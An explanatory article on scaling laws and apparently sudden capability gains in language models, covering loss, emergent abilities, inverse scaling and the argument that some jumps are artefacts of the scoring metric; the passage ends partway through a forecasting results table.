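# Sudden capability gains in machine learning as it scales, and what they mean for predictions of AI's limits

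## Scale, loss and the argument from present failure to future limit

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling up their training. As training grows, the models get better at predicting text, slowly but so regularly that researchers can forecast the improvement. Their performance on specific tasks improves less regularly. Scores on arithmetic or exam questions sometimes stay at chance level through a long series of ever larger models, then rise quickly. This matters for predictions about what the technology will never do, because they usually start from something it cannot do now.

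### What a language model learns to predict

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Each training step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

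The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To calculate the loss, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. The calculation below uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

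| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average, 3.38, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.05, which would lower the loss to 2.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here e^3.38 is about 29, so the first model did as well on this sentence as if it had been choosing evenly among 29 tokens each time. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

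Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate roughly six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. "Scale" refers to parameters, data and compute together.

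### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a smooth function of scale. Its simplest form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute one spent. It exists because text is only partly predictable: after "I really like" a writer may go on to "chocolate" or to "jazz", and no amount of training settles which. A fixes how large the gap above the floor is at a given amount of compute, and the exponent a fixes how fast the gap closes. Ten times more compute always multiplies the gap by 10^(-a).

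Kaplan and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how loss falls with scale in language models. Their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and for a network of fixed size, shape hardly affected the loss within wide limits. They did not fit a floor to the loss, though they noted that the curve must flatten out before it reaches zero. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, and 10^(-0.050) is 0.89, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. According to Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, lowering the loss from 6 to 3 on the same curves took a million times more compute.

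Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and split the gap in two, with one term that shrinks as parameters (N) increase and another that shrinks as training tokens (D) do:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally. They traced part of the discrepancy to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every run, which gave short runs worse results than they could have achieved. To test their advice, they built Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above, with the same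 compute as Gopher, an older model four times its size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. "More scale" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the extra compute went into parameters or data.

The fitted numbers themselves needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected fit moves the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. When parameters and tokens grow in the best proportion, the two terms shrink together and the formula collapses into the simple one, with an exponent a = αβ/(α + β), which comes to about 0.18 on the corrected numbers. Since 10^(-0.18) is about 0.66, ten times more compute removes a third of whatever gap is left. Starting from Chinchilla:

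| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Gap above the floor | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.86 | 6.4 |

The first tenfold increase raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. That looks like a poor return on ten times the money, but it is a forecast, and most technologies offer none this definite. The rows far from the data are less reliable than those near it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, classes such laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ from one regime to another.

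### From loss to task scores

People care more about what a language model can do than about its loss, so researchers test its abilities separately, on what they call downstream tasks. Interpreting the scores requires knowing the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. It is 25 percent on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, 50 percent on a yes-or-no test, and close to zero when the model has to write out the exact sum of two three-digit numbers.

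Small improvements are also hard to detect near chance level. On a four-option test of 1,000 questions, a model that guesses scores 25 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 26 percent is hard to distinguish from one that guesses.

The loss can hide a new ability too, because it averages over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has more or less learned to add, but the average loss has fallen by only 0.0002, far too little to notice in the table above. Task scores can also hide improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which small models scored near chance. That loss was already improving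 among the small models, while their task scores did not improve.

The loss in a scaling law also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. Developers follow it with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training. That article published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's curve in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

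We can roughly measure how much pretraining perplexity leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined the scores of reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Among models with equal pretraining perplexity, scores still rose over time, at about 52 percent of the rate for the best open models (with an interval from 35 to 75 percent). It is unclear whether the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, and Ivanov makes no firm claim that it does.

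### Sudden along which axis?

A sudden gain is a rise much steeper than expected from the earlier part of the curve. People who disagree about sudden gains are sometimes looking at different curves.

When a plot has scale on the horizontal axis, each point is a separate, fully trained model. Wei and colleagues used plots of this kind to identify "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The points can be far apart. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and a score that jumps between the last two might have risen gradually if models of intermediate sizes had been trained.

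When the axis shows training time, the curve follows a single model through its training run. The average loss usually falls smoothly here too, but a particular skill may appear late and suddenly. In grokking, a much-studied case, a network that has long since memorised its training examples abruptly starts to get new ones right. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) discusses grokking alongside emergent abilities, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that a jump between models and a jump within one model may have different causes.

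The public sees AI progress over calendar time, which combines the effects of scale, new training methods and release dates. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Progress can speed up like this over calendar time even when the curve of performance against scale is smooth. Users can also notice a jump when the models have improved only slightly. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that two models from late 2025 had got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems came within reach.

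Charts of scale nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the value, usually by ten. This can make steady growth look sudden. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) demonstrates the effect with the straight line Y = 25 + 0.3X, which passes through 25.3, 28 and 55 at X = 1, 10 and 100. On an ordinary axis the line climbs at a constant rate, but when the three values are spaced equally, as on a logarithmic axis, it seems to rise slowly and then steeply. The article concludes that the thresholds in such charts may be an optical illusion.

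Wei gives two answers in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. GPT-3's leap in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters still appears on an ordinary axis, and developers enlarge their models by multiplying, so the logarithmic axis matches the steps they take. Both sides are partly right, and the shape of the curve doesn't settle the dispute. The important question is whether someone who had only the early points could have predicted the late ones. For the straight line, they could in principle, but in practice it depends on how early the points are. At X = 1, 2 and 5, the scores are 25.3, 25.6 and 26.5, which nobody could distinguish from a flat 25 on a test of 1,000 questions.

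Logarithmic axes can make progress look easier than it is, as well as more alarming. When both axes are logarithmic, the amount by which loss exceeds its floor in a scaling law falls along a straight line. Each tenfold step along the horizontal axis takes ten times the resources of the one before, but the straight line can look like steady progress for steady additions of resources.

### The argument from failure, and the objection to it

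A predicted limit is a claim that some method will not reach a stated capability, either at all or within a stated amount of scale. Many such claims rest on an argument of this form:

1. Today's systems, which use a certain method, fail at task X.
2. Larger systems that use the same method have failed at X too, and by just as much.
3. If more scale were going to bring success at X, some improvement would have shown by now.
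4. So more scale will not bring success at X.
5. More scale is all that the method has left to offer.
6. So the method cannot do X.

This is how people reason about most things, and usually they are right to. If doubling the dose of a drug does nothing, and doubling it again does nothing, a doctor stops. The objection is that performance can rise non-linearly:

1. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance while compute grew many times over, and then rose well above chance with no change of method.
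2. Before the rise, the record on those tasks looked the same as it would for a task that the method can never do.
3. So a flat record cannot by itself distinguish "not yet" from "never".
4. So it is unsafe to assume that improvement would have shown by now, and without that assumption the conclusion does not follow.

Wei and colleagues give an example of developers drawing a pessimistic conclusion from their own model's failure. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on it in the standard one-example format. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and scored above chance when trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴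 FLOP, roughly eight times as much.

One case like this shows that it can be wrong to conclude from a flat record that models will never succeed at a task, but it doesn't show how often that conclusion is wrong. Wei and colleagues also counted dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and they called these "prime candidates for future emergence". A sceptic in 2022 could have read the same list as a catalogue of limits, and the flat curves gave no reason to prefer either reading.

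Still, a flat curve is some evidence that a method can never do X, and a toy calculation shows how much. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to "never" and a 50 percent chance to the method first succeeding during one of the next six tenfold increases in compute, with each of the six equally likely. If the method still fails after three increases, the probability of "never" should rise to 67 percent. For someone who started at 10 percent, it should rise to 18 percent. Both estimates rise, but they depend mostly on the starting estimates, which rest on reasons other than the curve.

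Serious sceptics do give reasons to think that a present failure will persist as models scale. The Mind Matters article argues that language models do not understand what words mean or how they relate to the real world, and that scaling will not fix this. The possibility of a non-linear rise in capability does not answer that argument. Answering it requires asking whether models really lack this understanding, and whether the capability in question depends on it.

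The fifth premise, that the method has only scale left to offer, depends on what counts as the method. A model that learns X through reinforcement learning would refute the prediction if the method means whatever the leading companies do with neural networks, but not if it means pretraining alone. The probability of the forecast also depends on how far ahead it extends. In the toy calculation, the person who began at 50 percent should, after the three failures, give "never" a probability of 67 percent and "not within the next hundredfold increase" a probability of 78 percent.

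## Abilities that appeared abruptly in larger language models

Most of the evidence that task scores can stay at chance and then jump as models get larger comes from 2022. By then, several companies had trained families of models that differed mainly in size, so researchers could plot task scores against size.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

Early that year Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed to an odd combination. A developer could forecast the loss of a large model before training it, yet could not say which specific things the model would be able to do. They gave three examples from published results:

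- In three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 percent and the 175-billion one 80 percent.
- On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing earns 25 percent, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 percent. The 280-billion-parameter model reached 60.
- A family of Google models that write short programs went from solving 6 percent of problems to 13 percent when the parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. The previous hundredfold increase had brought very little.

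The addition result is the strongest of these examples. The program-writing models still failed at most problems after their jump. The Gopher family had no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in training compute, so its score may have risen gradually between those sizes.

Ganguli and colleagues compared performance on a single task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The comparison explains how average loss can fall smoothly as models grow while performance on single tasks jumps. It gives no reason to expect jumps, and they wrote that it was unclear when or why jumps happen.

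They also described a kind of surprise unrelated to the shape of a curve. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly after a model's release may have been there from the start.

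### The definition and the list

The word "emergent" came from physics. Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that nobody can understand a large collection of particles simply by extrapolating from a few of them, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in a 2022 blog post. Wei and colleagues adapted his general definition of emergence as "when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". For language models, they define an emergent ability more narrowly as one that only the larger models have, and they claim that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

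Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. These are some of the main entries:

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
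| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Instruction tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

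For the first six rows, the developers mostly used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt begins with a few solved examples of the task and the model's parameters don't change. The last three rows list techniques that help only large enough models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples include the intermediate steps, which leads the model to write out its own steps before answering. Models below about 10²³ FLOP did no better at word problems with these examples than with ordinary ones. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but raised scores at 68 billion.

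The same ability can appear at very different amounts of compute, so the last column does not show a fixed requirement for each one. Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting both get a model to write down intermediate steps, but scratchpads began to help at less than a thousandth of the compute. The tasks differed, and the scratchpad models had also received extra training on writing the steps. Soon after the instruction-tuning result, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance, while the middle-sized PaLM, trained with less compute than either, was above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes in architecture may explain this. They do not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

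The threshold also depends on what counts as having the ability. The list puts three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got 8 percent of additions right, which is far above chance for an exact sum but too unreliable for practical use. Ganguli and colleagues used the same results and placed the transition somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### How BIG-Bench measured a breakthrough

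Judging by eye whether a curve jumps is unreliable, so the team behind BIG-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues, defined two measures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use them too. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the scores of n models on a task, from the smallest model to the largest, and let I be the overall improvement:

I = ±(highest score − lowest score)

The sign is plus if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and minus otherwise. Both measures divide I by a typical step between neighbouring models:

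Linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses the median. One huge step greatly raises the mean but barely changes the median, so a curve with a single jump gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. The table compares three sets of scores for four models. The middle row is an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), and the others are invented.

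| Scores, smallest to largest model (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 33, 62, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 5, 6, 90 | 1.8 | 85 |

Linearity cannot exceed the number of steps, here three, and it reaches that value when all the steps are equal. Breakthroughness has no upper limit and is sensitive to differences among the low scores. The second and third rows both describe a model family that does well at the task only at its largest size, yet their breakthroughness differs tenfold. Where true performance is flat, the median step is mostly noise. A test with more questions reduces that noise, so it will tend to show higher breakthroughness for the same models.

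Srivastava and colleagues found that the tasks that improved steadily mostly drew on knowledge or memorisation. Breakthrough tasks often had several steps or components, or a brittle scoring rule. Berti and colleagues listed detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and arithmetic with a modified operation as examples with high breakthroughness. The jumps disappeared under scores that gave partial credit, which became the main objection to the idea that abilities appear abruptly.

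The distinction also appears during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots accuracy on 12 high-linearity tasks and 6 high-breakthroughness tasks against perplexity on held-out text. Accuracy rose gradually on the high-linearity tasks, but on the high-breakthroughness tasks it rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. At about that point, the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to distinguish the right options from the wrong ones.

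Wei and colleagues labelled all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Two of them judged each task, and they called it emergent only if both were confident that it was.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat: no model better than chance | 45 |
| Other (too noisy, unrelated to scale, falling and so on) | 40 |

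The emergent tasks had no clear theme. They made up a high proportion of the tasks on analogies, word senses, truthfulness and social reasoning, but a surprisingly low proportion of those on arithmetic and mathematics, even though arithmetic had supplied the most famous example. Visual reasoning tasks stayed flat most often (8 of 13), as expected for models trained only on text. Classifying tasks this way is partly a matter of judgment. For example, the chemical elements task scored high on breakthroughness but is listed as improving smoothly.

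These counts help show how often it is wrong to conclude from flat performance that models will keep failing, which the Word in Context case could not show. Before PaLM, even the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had done no better than chance on 87 of the tasks in the table. PaLM beat chance on 42 of them, nearly half, and its largest version used only about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. So in 2022, a flat curve on a BIG-Bench task was poor evidence that the next generation of models would fail too.

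That proportion should be discounted somewhat. Scoring above chance is a low bar, and a few of the tests were so short that a model could do it by luck. One of the emergent tasks has only 32 questions. PaLM also differed from its predecessors in its data and architecture, so the gains can't all be attributed to scale. People who submit tasks to a benchmark like this choose things they hope models might eventually do, so the collection is a biased sample of everything that models cannot do.

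### Curves that fall, and some that turn back up

If each larger model does worse, more scale seems to be the problem, so a falling curve looks like a much better reason for pessimism than a flat one.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such curves, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted tasks on which larger models did worse. The organisers tested the entries on models spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute, including private models that entrants could not tailor their tasks to. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, all of them third prizes, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in practice. Crowd workers found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time.

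McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- **Strong priors.** A model may follow text it has memorised when the prompt requires something else. Asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo, larger models more often corrected it.
- **Unwanted imitation.** Human writing contains bad reasoning, and a better predictor of human writing reproduces more of it.
- **Distractor tasks.** An easier task resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is not a type of, a model may answer the question without the "not".
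- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct, but they also fit a simpler and wrong rule.

The task called hindsight neglect belongs to the last group. The prompt describes ten bets and labels each as a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones lost. The model must then judge a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of gaining $5. Taking this bet is a mistake because it loses $46.70 on average, but this time the player wins. A model that has picked up the rule "winning means it was a good decision" consistently gets such questions wrong. Small models picked up no rule and guessed, while most model families fell below chance from about 10²² FLOP.

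Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested four PaLM models on the eleven prize tasks. The largest was trained with about five times more compute than any model in the contest. On hindsight neglect, the models scored 46.7, 20.0, 44.8 and 88.3 percent, from smallest to largest. Anyone extrapolating from the first two scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Performance followed this U shape on six of the eleven tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four.

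GPT-4 scored 100 percent on this task, according to McKenzie and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy falling across the company's earlier models and then recovering with GPT-4. The report uses the task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict, though it also describes accurately forecasting GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence about scale than the PaLM curve, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether it belonged in the same series as the earlier models.

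Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that a U shape appears when a task contains a distractor task. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which pulls their scores below chance, and large models can tell the two tasks apart. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it, but it would explain the results on hindsight neglect. It also suggests that a score well below chance is in one respect more hopeful than a score at chance, because the model has learned something systematic about the problem.

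Performance did not recover on every task where it had fallen with scale. McKenzie and colleagues object that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did well on one of the four tasks where performance had kept falling through PaLM, but it did poorly on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous phrase with a different ending. This fits their view that distractors and misleading examples should affect models less as they improve, while the influence of memorised text is harder to predict. Resistance to prompt injection, where text that the model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own, first improved with scale and then got worse.

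The prompt also affects how performance changes with scale. With one solved example in the prompt, all four tasks that had kept getting worse on PaLM became flat or U-shaped. When the example included written-out reasoning, accuracy on a logical inference task rose to nearly 100 percent at every model size. Later models reason at length by default. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), scores on the old prize tasks mostly rose or stayed flat as Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 reasoned for longer. The paper also presents new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so inverse scaling can reappear as reasoning length increases.

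### Disputes over the word

Some critics accept that scores rose but deny that the abilities were emergent. In a 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues asked whether these abilities are "just in-context learning", which means working out what to do from examples in the prompt. They tested four model families on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only slightly better than guessing when the prompt contained no solved examples, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at using examples, and that instruction tuning improves performance without giving models real reasoning ability. On this view, one general skill grew with scale, and there is no need to suppose that dozens of separate abilities suddenly appeared.

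Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have overtaken these findings, citing results such as o3's score of 87.7 percent on PhD-level science questions. This only partly meets the objection, because such models have had a great deal of post-training and their high scores don't isolate the effect of scale. A better reply is that the objection changes the explanation of the curves but not the curves themselves. Wei and colleagues defined their first group of abilities as tasks that a model can do with few-shot prompting, so finding that the examples are necessary does not contradict them. To make the jumps predictable, someone would also have to show that in-context learning improves smoothly and that its level at one scale predicts the addition score at the next.

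If Lu and colleagues are right, though, a model's current failures are weaker evidence of AI's limits, because a model that fails without examples in its prompt may succeed with them. When a test uses only one kind of prompt, the score depends on that choice as well as on the model's ability.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for a stricter use of the word "emergent", drawing on complexity science, the field that studies how large-scale order arises from many interacting parts. In that field, a property is emergent when a system has reorganised so that researchers can predict its behaviour from a short description in new terms, without the small-scale details. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. The change need not be abrupt. Krakauer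 and colleagues would therefore call an ability emergent only if researchers have found such simplified variables inside the network and shown that they explain the ability. They set a stricter standard for language models than for water because training adjusts every parameter individually, and an ability built piece by piece in this way may need no new organisation.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible case, a small network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, although nobody had programmed one. Krakauer and colleagues doubt even this case, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak.

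Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that a jump on a graph is a poor definition of emergence. He points out that if developers had trained only very large models, no ability would have counted as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, though the abilities would have been the same. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about the models, that neural networks are genuinely emergent systems. He argues that no one can derive what the whole network does from the simple arithmetic of each neuron, and he doubts that a detailed account of the parts would change that. Berti and colleagues accept Krakauer and colleagues' criterion and note that researchers have tested very few of Wei and colleagues' 137 catalogued abilities against it.

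Whether a sudden gain counts as "emergent" matters little for predicting what larger models will do. Krakauer and colleagues describe how a sudden gain could happen that they would not call emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place, so if a network assembles something like a program during training, its score could jump when the final piece is added. That jump would still surprise anyone who had extrapolated from the flat part of the curve.

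## How the choice of score can make steady improvement look sudden

A task score can jump even when the models themselves improve steadily. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps were metric artefacts, meaning that they came from the way researchers had scored the answers. They argued that the models had improved steadily, but the scores showed the improvement only once it was well advanced. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They write that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they do not deny that language models could have real ones.

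### From a falling loss to a sudden score

Suppose that the loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls with the number of parameters N as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The exponent α is negative, and c is the model size at which the loss would be 1. Unlike the scaling laws for ordinary text, this formula lets the loss approach zero as models grow. That is reasonable for arithmetic because only one answer is right.

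A token's loss is −ln of its probability, so the probability of a correct token is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance is a gentler score. It counts the tokens that someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, it comes to about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of 30 tokens, the two scores look like this:

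| Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0000001% | 15 |
| 0.70 | 0.002% | 9 |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Suppose a correct answer is 30 tokens long and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each token right. An exact-match score counts the answer as correct only if every token is right. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the expected number of errors from 15 to 6, but the exact-match score stays near zero. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts expected errors only from 3 to 0.3, but the exact-match score rises by 70 percentage points, from about 4% to 74%.

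Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. One forgotten carry in a sum can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster, the model's rate of fully correct answers is higher than p^L, so the real curve should start to rise somewhat earlier.

Under this formula, longer answers shift the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size without changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as replacing c with a larger constant, c·L^(1/|α|). The available models then fall on a different part of the curve. Even the small models may be on the part that visibly rises when answers are short, but most models are on the flat part when answers are long.

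Fitting the formula to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition gives a rough check. A curve that passes through 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion gives about half a percent at 6 billion. The actual scores below that size were under 1 percent, so the jump doesn't require a break in the underlying trend. But the fit needs an exponent of about −0.93, which means that ten times more parameters would remove 88 percent of the loss on these answers. In the curves Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, ten times more compute removed about 11 percent. The scoring rule can explain the shape of the addition curve, but not why addition improved so much faster than text prediction in general.

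Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there is nothing to multiply. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the model's probability for the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

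*From Approximation to Emergence* puts this in general form. Suppose a hidden score z grows steadily with scale s, as z = a·log s + b, and a question is marked correct whenever z exceeds a threshold τ. The result on that question jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold even though z doesn't jump. A whole test jumps only if many of its questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. If their thresholds are spread out, the average rises gradually. So an all-or-nothing score on each question can't by itself explain a sudden rise on a test with thousands of varied questions.

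### Rare successes and small tests

Schaeffer and colleagues' other main explanation is that test sets are too small. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. In the table above, a model with p = 0.70 gets the whole answer right about once in 44,000 attempts, and a model with p = 0.50 does so about once in a billion. The two would look the same on any ordinary test. The scarcity of large models adds to the problem, since it leaves few points on the rising part of the curve.

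One remedy is to write many more questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced an easier one, PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They randomly sample the model's answers to each question until r of them are right, where r is only 1 or 2, instead of letting it answer once. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stop at about 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect success rates around 1 in 100,000.

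Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. One task, Emoji Movie, asks the model to name a film from a string of emojis. It is a standard example of a task on which small models score zero and larger ones suddenly do much better. When measured with PassUntil, the small models succeeded occasionally, and the success rate rose with model size. The results lay close to the curve exp(−c·N^(−α)), which has the same form as the exact-match formula above, with its constants written differently.

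They then used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the scores of the 2.4-billion one. Fitting a separate curve to each question gave these results:

| Task | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
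| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

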